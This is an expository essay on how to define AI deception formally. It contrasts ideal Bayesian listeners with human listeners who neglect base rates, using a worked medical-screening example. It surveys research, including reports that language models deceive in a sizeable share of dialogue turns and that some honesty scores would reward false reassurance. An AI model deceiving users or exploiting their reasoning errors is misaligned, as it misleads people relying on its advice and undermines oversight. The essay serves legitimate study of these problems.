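# Defining AI deception: the ideal rational listener and the actual human listener

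## Why a test for deception needs a model of the listener

In AI research, deception usually means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses this definition and treats deception as a kind of manipulation, as opposed to rational persuasion, which works through reasoning and evidence. Deception matters for AI safety because people take advice from AI systems about their health, money and votes, and because developers rely partly on what these systems report to supervise them. To train a model not to deceive, or to check whether the training worked, developers need a definition precise enough for a computer to apply.

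Outright lies are easy to test for, but a system can also leave someone badly wrong while making only true statements, through its choice of which ones to make and how to word them. A formal test therefore has to compare what the person believed before and after the message, and consider whether another message would have done better. Because the effect of a message depends on the person, the test needs a model of how a listener turns a message into a belief. The two main candidates are an ideal reasoner who applies the rules of probability without error and a model of how people actually reason, including their mistakes. The same true sentence can count as deceptive under one model and not under the other.

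The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence.

### Variables, arrows and equations

Much of the formal work on the problem uses structural causal models, a tool from the study of causation. A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) writes these equations with := instead of = because each one is an assignment and runs one way. For example, air pressure determines a barometer's reading, but not the reverse. To work out what would happen if somebody forced a variable to a certain value, an analyst replaces that variable's equation with the value and recomputes everything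 downstream.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that chooses posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and the posts and the opinion together affect how often the user clicks. The system is rewarded for clicks. The model has one equation for opinion and another for clicks, but it has none for the choice of posts until training supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing them.

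An AI adviser fits the same shape. Its message affects a person's belief, the belief affects what the person does, and the action affects the adviser's reward:

message → belief → action → reward

The relevant equation is the one for belief, the listener equation f. It gives f(m), the probability the listener assigns to some claim after receiving message m. This probability also depends on the listener's prior, the probability they assigned to the claim beforehand, but the prior is fixed within any one case, so the notation omits it.

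Suppose one adviser reports a patient's test result accurately and is rewarded when the patient books the right follow-up, while another exaggerates the result to sell a treatment. Their graphs are identical. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable through its decision exactly when the variable lies on a directed path from that decision to the reward. The patient's belief lies on such a path for both advisers, so both can have an incentive to control it. The theorem is useful because it applies even when the quantitative relations between the variables are unknown. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such results can't support finer comparisons, such as how strong one incentive is relative to another. The difference between informing and misleading a patient is also quantitative, because it depends on how far the patient's belief moves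 and in which direction.

### Removing the incentive to act through beliefs

One could still try to stop deception at the level of the arrows, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out how in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world delicate when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. Nobody wants to specify which political beliefs an AI system should reward, so they propose removing any incentive for the system to influence those beliefs.

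Under this method, the designer picks a default action for the agent, works out what value the delicate variable would have had under that default, and scores the agent's real action as if the variable had taken that value. Effects that don't pass through the delicate variable still count. In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it will take the short way.

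That is what one wants for barging, but for beliefs it gives up too much, because it removes the incentive to inform along with the incentive to deceive. If the patient's belief is the delicate variable and silence is the default action, the designer scores every message as if the patient had heard nothing and still thought the disease unlikely. An accurate report, a wild exaggeration and a remark about the weather therefore all earn the same reward through the patient's belief.

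*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) reports this problem in a signalling game. A signaller sees a number drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2, and a second player, who sees only the signal, bets on the number. The signaller earns a reward when the bet is right, but in about one round in ten it could earn more by steering the bet to a particular wrong number. When the signaller was trained with a path-specific objective, it couldn't affect its own reward, so all policies were equally good and the agents learned nothing. The method did better in a second game, where a weak or strong player decides whether to defend or retreat while a possible attacker watches. That player's reward also depended directly on its own move, so it still had a reason to behave honestly after the path through the attacker was cut. An assistant whose whole job is telling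 people things has no such direct reward, so the same training would leave it without a reason to be honest.

An alternative called shielding checks each candidate policy against a definition of deception and rejects the ones that fail. It recovered the honest policy in both games. But the check needs a definition of deception, including a rule for what the other player believes, so shielding doesn't avoid the original problem.

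The criterion from *Agent Incentives* is still used where cutting a path has fewer drawbacks. *MONA* (2025) uses it to prove that a short-sighted training method removes an agent's incentive to control future states and rewards, but not its incentive to control the present state and reward.

A designer could split the path through belief into two arrows, one for honest information and one for covert influence, and cut only the second, but sorting messages onto the arrows requires already knowing how the person processes each message. That knowledge is the listener equation, so the line between informing and deceiving has to be drawn there. A similar proposal came up in the comments on Ward, Everitt and colleagues' post *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (2023), which describes manipulation as intentional and covert influence. A commenter suggested picturing a person as having a membrane,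 as a bacterium does, and defining manipulation as influence that pierces the membrane instead of entering through its channels. Everitt replied that any information a person receives alters the person's brain, and that it is hard to define a membrane variable that covert information bypasses and other information does not. This seems right, and it applies to any scheme for splitting the path.

Even a full set of equations might not be enough to judge an AI system's influence on a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand but endorse afterwards. The paper points out that one can keep every number in the model, interpret the model differently, and make the same influence look desirable. It is mainly about influence on what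 people want, though, and there is no neutral standard for which of Bob's preferences should count. Beliefs are easier in this respect because there is a standard to compare them with.

### The deception test

The comparison used here is with what the speaker itself takes to be true. Let q be the speaker's credence, the probability the AI system gives to the claim. Then a message m is deceptive relative to f if the speaker could have sent some other message m′ for which

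|f(m′) − q| < |f(m) − q|

In words, another available message would have left the listener's belief closer to the speaker's own. This is a working notation for comparing listeners. Published definitions differ from it and from one another.

The test measures a message against q, not against the facts, so a system that faithfully passes on an honest mistake does not count as deceptive. The result also depends on which other messages the speaker could have sent. If the speaker could always have added another paragraph of clarification, almost every message fails, so anyone who applies the test has to say which alternatives were realistic.

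The deception test's larger omission is intent. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, the system both trades and conceals it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the system selects the false report for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore reserves the word "deceit" for outputs produced with an intent to mislead and to achieve an objective. Because the deception test has no intent requirement, an assistant that picked its sentences by coin toss would fail whenever the toss selected a misleading one.

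That is a serious gap for some purposes. An engineer who wants to predict how a system will behave in a new setting needs to know why it sent the misleading message, and so does anyone assigning blame. But a definition that restored intent would still need f, because intending to mislead means intending to move the listener's belief away from the truth, and which messages do that depends on the listener.

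### Bayes' rule, exact and weighted

The standard equation for an ideal listener is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true after the listener has taken the evidence into account. From here on, an ideal listener is one who follows Bayes' rule exactly and has unlimited computing power.

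A human listener needs an equation that can go wrong in the ways people go wrong. The most common choice descends from a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether, and puts an exponent on each term:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

When c = d = 1, this reduces to Bayes' rule. The listener under-reacts to new evidence if c is below 1 and over-reacts if c is above 1. If d is below 1, the listener gives too little weight to the prior, an error known as base-rate neglect. At d = 0, the listener ignores the prior.

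The formula is appealing partly because taking logarithms makes it linear, with c and d as the slopes. An experimenter can then estimate both from people's answers, as *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) does. That paper writes α for the weight on the evidence and β for the weight on the prior, while *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi 2026) reverses the two letters, so using c and d avoids confusion. Researchers disagree about which values fit real people.

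### One test result and two true messages

The rest of the discussion uses one illustrative case, with invented messages. A patient is screened for a disease that 1% of people in the patient's position have, and both the patient and an AI assistant know that figure. The test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 9% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/9, or 10. The patient tests positive. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to convert prior odds of 1 to 99 into posterior odds of 10 to 99, so the probability q is 10/109, or 9.2%.

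The assistant could send either of these:

- Message m: "Positive, and the test is right about nine times in ten."
- Message n: "Of 100 people like you who test positive, about 9 have the disease."

Both are true. Across everyone screened, the test gives the correct answer about 91% of the time.

Suppose the patient takes "nine times in ten" as shorthand for the two error rates above, and reads nothing into the assistant's choice of that sentence over another. An ideal listener then does the same calculation as the assistant and gets a 9.2% chance of disease. (Reading the phrase as exactly 90% in both directions gives a likelihood ratio of 9 and a chance of 8.3%, a difference that doesn't matter here.) A human listener with c = 1 and d = 0.5 weighs the evidence correctly but takes the square root of the prior odds, which turns 1 to 99 into roughly 1 to 10. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio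 of 10 makes the odds about even, so this patient leaves believing there is about a 50% chance of having the disease.

Message n leaves no updating to do, since it states the answer. Assume that both listeners simply adopt it.

| Listener | Belief after m | Belief after n | Speaker's credence q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (c = 1, d = 1) | 9.2% | about 9% | 9.2% |
| Human (c = 1, d = 0.5) | about 50% | about 9% | 9.2% |

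Relative to the ideal listener, m is not deceptive. It could hardly be better. Relative to the human listener it is deceptive by a wide margin, because n was available and would have left the patient some 41 percentage points closer to q. (Read to the letter, the test also faults n in the ideal listener's case, for rounding 9.2 down to 9. Any practical version needs a tolerance for that sort of thing.)

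The human listener in the table makes a realistic error. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes giving a problem with the same numbers to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them answered that a woman who tests positive has an 80% to 90% chance of having breast cancer. Another 19% answered 1%, as if the test result were uninformative. With c = 1, an answer of 80% or more requires d to be about 0.2 or lower, so a patient with d = 0.5 gives a more accurate estimate than most of those doctors.

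Gigerenzer's remedy was to replace the percentages with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive, so 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer. By the end of the session, 87% of the gynaecologists could translate the percentages into counts like these and work out the answer. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998) reports an earlier experiment that compared the two formats on four diagnostic problems. Physicians got the right answer in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with counts, so more than half of their answers were wrong even with counts.

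The two formats carry the same information, with the same prior and the same likelihood ratio, so an ideal listener would treat them alike, but the physicians did not. If the f in the listener equation is to describe people, it therefore has to take the actual wording as its input. The weighted Bayes rule uses only the prior and the likelihood ratio, so it can describe how people respond to at most some ways of presenting them. Message n is simpler than Gigerenzer's counts because it gives the patient the final figure, with no arithmetic to do. People would plausibly adopt that figure, but these experiments did not test whether they do.

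The choice of f also determines how far a speaker could shift the listener's belief. Kobayashi studies a sender who can release information in stages to a receiver who follows the weighted rule. When d is below 1, the sender in his main example does better with two stages than with one, even if the first contains no information, because every round of updating pulls the receiver's belief towards 50%. For the patient, a first message with no content, and so a likelihood ratio of 1, moves the belief from 1% to about 9%. If m follows, the belief rises to about 76%, whereas m alone would have taken it to 50%. Real patients may not update this way when a message tells them nothing. But if they do, an assistant could alarm them more by sending an empty message before m, while an ideal listener would still be at 9.2% after both messages.

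Whether m is honest therefore depends on which equation we use for f. The test could judge the assistant's words by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from them or by what the patient will conclude, and we can't choose between them by checking whether the sentence is true.

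## The listener assumed in existing formal definitions

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have written formal definitions of deception that all rely on some listener equation f. Building f requires choosing a prior, a speaker model (the listener's assumption about how the speaker chooses what to say), and a rule for updating on the message. Most published definitions specify only one or two of these.

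### Lying and deceiving

Lying is simpler to define than deception because the definition doesn't depend on how the listener interprets the message. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, models a sender who knows the true state of the world and a receiver who doesn't, and assumes that some messages have accepted meanings. A message that means the state is in a particular set is a lie if the true state is not in that set.

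Deception does require a model of how the receiver interprets messages. Sobel writes μ(θ | m) for the probability that the receiver gives to state θ after message m, which plays the part of f. If θ is the true state, m is deceptive when the sender could have sent some other message n such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a distribution that assigns the true state zero probability, and n leaves the true state with nonzero probability. In words, m leaves the receiver with a mixture of the beliefs that n would have produced and beliefs that favor only false states.

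Suppose a patient has a cold. After n, the patient would give a cold 50%, flu 30% and pneumonia 20%. After m, the figures are 30%, 58% and 12%, which are the first set multiplied by 0.6, with the remaining 40 percentage points added to flu. So m is deceptive, even though it leaves the patient closer to the truth about pneumonia.

Sobel proves that an equivalent condition holds for odds, which is easier to check. Message m is deceptive if, for some n,

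μ(θ | m) / μ(θ′ | m) ≤ μ(θ | n) / μ(θ′ | n)

for every false state θ′, with strict inequality for at least one. In the example, the odds of a cold against flu fall from 5 to 3 to about 1 to 2, while the odds against pneumonia stay at 5 to 2. When there are only two states, any two messages that produce different beliefs can be ranked, and the worse one is deceptive.

Unlike Sobel's sender, the AI assistant in the screening case doesn't know whether the patient has the disease. If the patient is healthy, message m ("right about nine times in ten") is deceptive relative to the human listener, because n ("about 9 have the disease") would have left the patient more confident of being healthy. If the patient is ill, the verdict is reversed, because n leaves the patient thinking the chance of disease is 9%, while m leaves them thinking it is 50%. For lies by uncertain senders, Sobel suggests treating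 what the sender knows as the state. Doing the same for deception means comparing the listener's belief with the speaker's credence q, as in the deception test.

### What the listener assumes about the speaker

Sobel's definition accepts any μ, and the paper describes two in detail. A rational receiver knows how often each state occurs, P(θ), and how often the sender sends each message in each state, σ(m | θ), and applies Bayes' rule:

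μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) P(θ) / Σ σ(m | θ′) P(θ′)

A credulous receiver takes the accepted meaning of the message as true, rules out every state that meaning excludes, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. This is also Bayes' rule with the same prior, but the credulous receiver assumes that the speaker says only true things and that the speaker's choice among them reveals nothing more about the state.

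Letters of recommendation show how much the choice of listener matters. If all referees inflate by one grade, "good" means average and "outstanding" means good. A rational reader subtracts a grade and isn't deceived, even though the letters are lies. A credulous reader rates every candidate one grade too high. Sobel discusses a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which some receivers are credulous and the sender's exaggerations deceive only them. He adds that a "reasonable" receiver could be credulous, fully rational or something in between, and that whether a message counts as deceptive depends on which is meant.

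Sobel takes μ from the sender's own model of the receiver, so a sender who misjudges the receiver can set out to deceive and fail. For an AI system, that would make f the system's guess about the patient. A regulator or developer would probably prefer to supply f independently, because otherwise a system with a poor grasp of how patients think could mislead them badly and still pass.

Skyrms, a philosopher, wanted a definition that would cover animals and even bacteria, which have no beliefs. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote and criticise the definition in his 2010 book. Under that definition, a signal is deceptive if it is misleading, meaning that it moves the probabilities of states in the wrong direction, and if it systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The probabilities are objective because they follow from how often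 each state occurs and how often senders use each signal in that state. The receiver's response matters only for working out who gains.

Fallis and Lewis keep this approach. In their examples, the states are equally likely, and the receiver always responds as well as possible to the sender's strategy, as if the receiver knew that strategy. So although Skyrms avoids talk of credences, the probabilities are those of an ideal listener with a correct prior and a correct model of the speaker.

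That has an odd consequence for fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eat the males who respond. When the mimicry was new, the signal misled males by making a mate seem much more probable than a predator. Once the two species reach an equilibrium, males still get eaten, but the signal raises the probabilities of mate and predator in the same proportion and rules out only the possibility that neither is nearby. Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude that the signal is no longer misleading or deceptive, though they concede that it seems deceptive.

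People who use AI systems may well be in the position of the early fireflies, because their speaker models come from experience with other speakers. A proposal by Gregory McWhirter, which Fallis and Lewis also discuss, fits this situation because its receiver knows only how the average sender behaves. If most people say "I am innocent" only when they are, the receiver will tend to believe a guilty person who says it too. Fallis and Lewis reject the proposal as a definition of deception, but it describes a plausible speaker model for someone meeting a new system.

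### What the message is compared with

Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. Fallis and Lewis object with the example of a shell game in which a ball is under one of three cups. A player turns over the third cup and finds nothing, so the probabilities go from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One false location is now more probable, so by Skyrms's rule the player has been misled, but the player has obviously learned something. Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading only if it makes the whole distribution less accurate. Formal epistemologists disagree about the right measure of accuracy, but the player's probabilities become more accurate on all the measures they have proposed.

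The repair works for the shell game, where whoever turns over the cup sees what is there, but it works less well when the speaker is uncertain. Suppose the screened patient is healthy and the positive result is a false alarm. An honest report lowers an ideal listener's probability that the patient is healthy from 99% to 90.8%, so it is misleading by either rule, although the assistant could not have done better with what it knew. If the clinic also earns money from follow-up appointments, the honest report seems to count as deceptive too.

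Sobel avoids this by comparing a message with the other messages the sender could have sent. One reason is that a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving if the comparison were with the prior. The drawback is that withholding information can count as deception. If full disclosure is possible, a partial truth is deceptive by Sobel's definition, even when it leaves the receiver better informed than before. Fallis and Lewis would call that keeping someone in the dark. Ordinary usage seems divided to me, but the stricter standard is more useful for a medical assistant, because without it an assistant that never mentioned the positive result would not count as deceptive.

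### Belief inferred from action

In 2023 Ward, Everitt and colleagues proposed a definition that does not use an updating rule. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it.

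In their worked example, a weak or strong signaller defends or retreats while a possible attacker watches. The signaller is strong nine times in ten. It earns 2 points for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one.

If the attacker attacks only signallers who retreat, a weak signaller earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends, as a strong one does. Since both types defend, the attacker does best to hold back, which is the right choice nine times in ten.

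Suppose the signaller is weak. The attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, whereas it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. By the definition, the attacker therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller does not believe this. It defends in order to prevent the attack, because a weak signaller would prefer to retreat and earn 3 if the attacker were going to hold back regardless. All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the attacker.

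An ideal listener in the attacker's place would put the chance that the signaller is strong at 90% both before and after the signal, since both types defend. The signal is therefore not misleading under Skyrms's rule or Fallis and Lewis's repaired version of it. Under Sobel's definition it is misleading, because the weak signaller could have retreated instead, which would have made weakness seem at least as likely as strength. The attacker attacks after a retreat, which makes sense only if a retreat would have had that effect.

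Ward and colleagues' definition treats the attacker's 90% as plain belief, because the attacker acts on it. For the patient, the verdict depends on the probability above which they would accept treatment. If that threshold is 30%, a listener at 50% acts as though the disease were present and a listener at 9.2% does not. If it is 60%, messages m and n lead to the same choice, and the 41-percentage-point gap between them has no effect on the verdict.

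Researchers still use this definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it partly because it avoids claims about what goes on in a machine's mind. The paper notes that an agent's behaviour can't reveal what it believes about a claim if it would act the same way whether the claim was true or false. An experimenter can change a software system's input and run it again, but predicting what a patient would have done requires a model of the patient. Sahbane and colleagues supplied a model of the target by giving it a Nash equilibrium policy, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The definition would apply just as well to a muddled listener, but their experiments assumed a rational one.

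A recent survey defines deception by its effects and leaves out intent. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, "under some bounded rationality or decision model".
- The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaller's own belief.

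Rationality here requires only that the receiver's actions fit their beliefs. A patient who thinks the chance of disease is 50% and accepts treatment can be rational, however they arrived at 50%. This openness about how beliefs are formed looks deliberate, since the survey criticises game-theoretic accounts for presuming full rationality. But the third condition can't be checked without knowing what the receiver came to believe, so the result still depends on the choice of f.

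### Scores for training AI systems

Training an AI system requires a score, since a yes-or-no verdict gives little guidance about how to improve. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, proposed one based on regret. Their example has a speaker, Sam, selling a house to a listener, Luca. Luca starts with a prior, updates it using a model of how Sam chooses what to say, and takes the action that then looks best. Luca's model of Sam may be wrong. The score is

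regret = expected reward acting on the prior − expected reward acting after the conversation

Sam is deceptive if Luca would have been better off never talking to him. The reward can be how well Luca's decision turns out, how accurate Luca's beliefs are, or a mixture. The paper counts positive regret as deception, so regret must be Luca's reward from never talking to Sam minus Luca's reward from talking to him, although the printed formula subtracts in the other order.

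To see which version fits ordinary judgement, the researchers showed 50 people ten interactions from each of three scenarios, 1,500 in all, and asked them to rate how deceptive each was from 1 to 5. The correlations with those ratings were:

| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

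People's ratings followed damage to beliefs more closely than damage to outcomes, which supports tests that look at beliefs. The combined score came from a regression, and if the regression used these same ratings, the score would almost certainly fit them at least as well as either part alone. The low figures for nutrition matter more here. The researchers suggest that raters were unsure about f, which is how the listener would interpret what the speaker said.

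Regret compares a conversation with no conversation, so total silence always scores zero. An assistant that withheld the positive test result would count as neutral.

A year later, two of the same researchers, working with new colleagues, replaced regret with a score based directly on the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, describe the world as a list of facts φ, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the listener's beliefs b as a probability for each. If the speaker takes n turns, then

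belief misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute errors over all the facts, b₀ is the listener's belief at the start, and bₙ is the belief at the end. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

Because the score sums the changes in the listener's errors, a speaker can offset a lie with a truth. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage and a 50% chance that it is big. The seller truthfully says that it has a garage and falsely says that it is big, and the buyer moves to 90% on both. The error about the garage falls by 0.4 and the error about the size rises by 0.4, so the score is zero.

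The score also fails when the speaker is uncertain. In the paper's tasks the speaker knows the facts, but the medical assistant knows only that the chance of disease is 9.2%. If the patient adopts that figure, the expected error is 2 × 0.092 × 0.908, or about 0.167. The error falls to about 0.100 if the patient stays at the prior of 1%, and to 0.092 if the assistant persuades the patient that there is no chance of disease. An assistant trained to minimise this score would therefore learn to give false reassurance. Comparing the listener's belief with q avoids the problem.

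### The naive listener and its stand-in

When its method calls for an explicit listener, the 2025 paper uses a "naive" one, who assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. This assumption can be read in two ways. If 1 − ε is the speaker's reliability, Bayes' rule still gives the prior its full weight. With ε at 5%, the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so a patient who is initially 1% confident of having a disease and hears "you have the disease" should move to odds of 19 to 99, or about 16%. But the paper also describes the listener as ending up 1 − ε confident in each stated fact, which would put the patient at 95%. The two readings agree only when the prior is 50%. In the weighted Bayes rule, the first listener has c = d = 1, and the second has c = 1 and d = 0, which is complete base-rate neglect.

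The assumption also covers only what the speaker states. In the house-selling task, the house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy neighbourhood. A seller could mention only the garage and the basement. The 1 − ε rule doesn't specify what the buyer should infer about features the seller leaves out, so a naive buyer presumably infers nothing from their omission.

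In practice, the researchers computed belief misalignment by asking a language model what the listener now believed, rather than by using this formula. They gave the model the dialogue so far and the listener's private information. The prior, the speaker model and the updating rule are therefore implicit in the language model's answers, and could change with a different language model.

They checked the score against 20 human annotators, who rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings, at 0.788. A score that measures only how far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction, was second at 0.738. Asking a language model whether each statement was deceptive gave 0.672, and counting falsehoods gave 0.609. With 60 dialogues, the gap between the top two scores is too small to mean much. More importantly, the annotators were onlookers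 judging the speaker, and the listeners in the dialogues were language models. The agreement therefore shows that the score matches people's sense of what deception looks like, but not that the stand-in predicts what a human buyer or patient would come to believe.

The paper's main findings need the same caution. It reports that eight models, all now well behind the frontier, were deceptive in about 26% of dialogue turns without being told to deceive. That figure matches the average of the language-model judge's statement-by-statement verdicts over the four tasks, so it doesn't seem to depend on a listener model. Models trained on human feedback, the standard method for making them safe and helpful, were deceptive at an average rate of 43%. Instructions to deceive raised deceptiveness by up to 31%.

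The researchers then trained a small model to lower belief misalignment in the house-selling task. It scored 0.11, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reduction of 77.6%. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 against 0.53. Part of that drop may be due to honesty, since a small house in a noisy neighbourhood is harder to sell when described truthfully. The training used a stand-in listener, so how much more honest the model would be with people depends on how closely the stand-in resembles them.

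### Three Bayesian buyers

Calling a listener "Bayesian" specifies how the listener updates, but not the listener's prior or trust in the speaker. Suppose a seller says that the neighbourhood is quiet, and three buyers all apply Bayes' rule exactly. The first starts out 50% confident that it is quiet, thinks the seller is right 95% of the time, and ends at 95%. The second trusts the seller just as much but has heard about the traffic, so this buyer starts at 10% and ends at 68%. The third starts at 50% and stays there, assuming that sellers say this about every house. The same statement raises their confidence by 45, 58 and 0 percentage points respectively.

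The definitions differ in just these respects, as well as in what they compare the listener's belief with:

| Definition | Prior | Speaker model | Updating rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, rational receiver | True frequency of states | Sender's actual strategy | Bayes | Other available messages |
| Sobel, credulous receiver | True frequency of states | Says only true things | Bayes | Other available messages |
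| Skyrms; Fallis and Lewis | True frequency of states | Sender's actual strategy | Bayes | Before the signal |
| Ward and colleagues | Part of the game | Implicit in the target's policy | None; belief inferred from action | The facts |
| Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) | Listener's own | Listener's own, possibly wrong | Bayes | No conversation |
| Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), naive listener | Listener's own | Right with probability 1 − ε | Bayes, or prior ignored | Start of the conversation |
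| Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), as measured | Implicit in a language model | Implicit in a language model | Implicit in a language model | Start of the conversation |
| Chen and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | Speaker's own belief |

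## What an ideal Bayesian listener can be led to believe

The three house buyers all follow Bayes' rule and still disagree about the neighbourhood, so a definition that appeals to an ideal listener has to specify more than the rule. Besides exact updating and unlimited computation, people who use the phrase "ideal listener" may assume that the listener draws conclusions from what the speaker left unsaid and has a correct model of the speaker. These last two assumptions require knowledge of the speaker, which reasoning alone can't supply. For example, a patient who hears nothing about a test result can't tell what the silence means without knowing when the clinic would have contacted them.

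### The case for the ideal standard

The most practical argument for judging an AI system by an ideal listener is that nobody has to measure how people reason. Given a prior and a speaker model, Bayes' rule gives one number, whereas the weighted rule needs values of c and d that researchers dispute. The number is the same for every audience with the same prior and speaker model, so a developer can test a message once instead of separately for doctors and patients.

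Fairness is another argument for the ideal standard. If a patient hears an accurate report but gets the arithmetic wrong, it seems harsh to call the assistant a deceiver. The ideal standard attributes the mistake to the patient and treats listeners as people who can weigh evidence.

Lies can also pass a deception test based on a human listener. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the patient with c = 1 and d = 0.5 that the medical test is worthless. The patient then gives the positive result a likelihood ratio of 1 but, because of base-rate neglect, still ends up at 9.1%. That is almost exactly the assistant's own credence of 9.2%, so the lie passes the deception test with any reasonable tolerance. An ideal listener who believed the same lie would stay at 1%, so the lie would fail the deception test. Judging by an ideal listener therefore removes the reward for falsehoods that happen to cancel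 out people's mistakes.

### How far an ideal listener's beliefs can move

The ideal standard would be most attractive if ideal listeners were hard to mislead, and in one respect they are. Suppose the speaker follows a policy that fixes the probability of each message in each state of the world, and the listener knows the policy. Then the listener's beliefs after the various messages average back to the prior:

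Σ P(m) × P(claim | m) = P(claim)

Each term on the left is the probability that the speaker sends m and the claim is true. Adding these up over all messages gives the probability that the claim is true.

In the screening case, 9.81% of people test positive, and an ideal listener who learns of a positive result raises the probability of disease to 9.17%. The other 90.19% test negative, which lowers the probability to about 0.11%. The weighted average is still the initial 1%, so a clinic could frighten some ideal listeners only by reassuring others. This limit doesn't apply to the human listener with d = 0.5, who goes to about 50% after a positive result and 1.1% after a negative one. The weighted average is then 5.9%, so a clinic that reported every result accurately would still raise the average estimate nearly sixfold.

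The listener's average belief after hearing a message equals their prior only if the probabilities of the messages are calculated from that same prior. A speaker with a different prior expects a different average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove roughly that when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. If a patient starts at 10% and the assistant at 1%, the assistant expects an accurate test report to bring the patient down to about 6% on average. An assistant that trusts its own view therefore has some reason to share evidence with an ideal listener.

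A stronger result limits how often an ideal listener becomes confident of something false. Suppose the claim is false. Each message multiplies the listener's odds on it by P(m | claim true) / P(m | claim false), and since the claim is false, messages arrive with the probabilities P(m | claim false). The average multiplier is therefore

Σ P(m | claim false) × P(m | claim true) / P(m | claim false) = Σ P(m | claim true) ≤ 1

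So the odds on a false claim don't grow on average, however long the conversation lasts. Jean Ville turned this kind of fact into a bound in 1939, and Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, proves it in a few lines. Imagine stopping the conversation at the moment the odds first reach some level x. The average odds at that point can't exceed the starting odds, and every conversation that got there contributes at least x to the average. Hence

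chance of ever reaching odds x ≤ starting odds / x

A listener who begins undecided has starting odds of 1 to 1, and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. If the listener knows the speaker's policy, the chance that they ever become 99% confident of the falsehood is therefore at most 1 in 99, however cunning the speaker is.

If a healthy patient is an ideal Bayesian who starts out believing they have a 1% chance of being ill, the probability that they are ever led to raise that estimate to 50% is also at most 1 in 99. The human listener reaches 50% after a single false positive, which 9% of healthy people get.

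### Reading silence as bad news

A speaker who can't lie to an ideal listener might still try to hide information by staying silent. Whether that works depends on what the listener infers from the silence.

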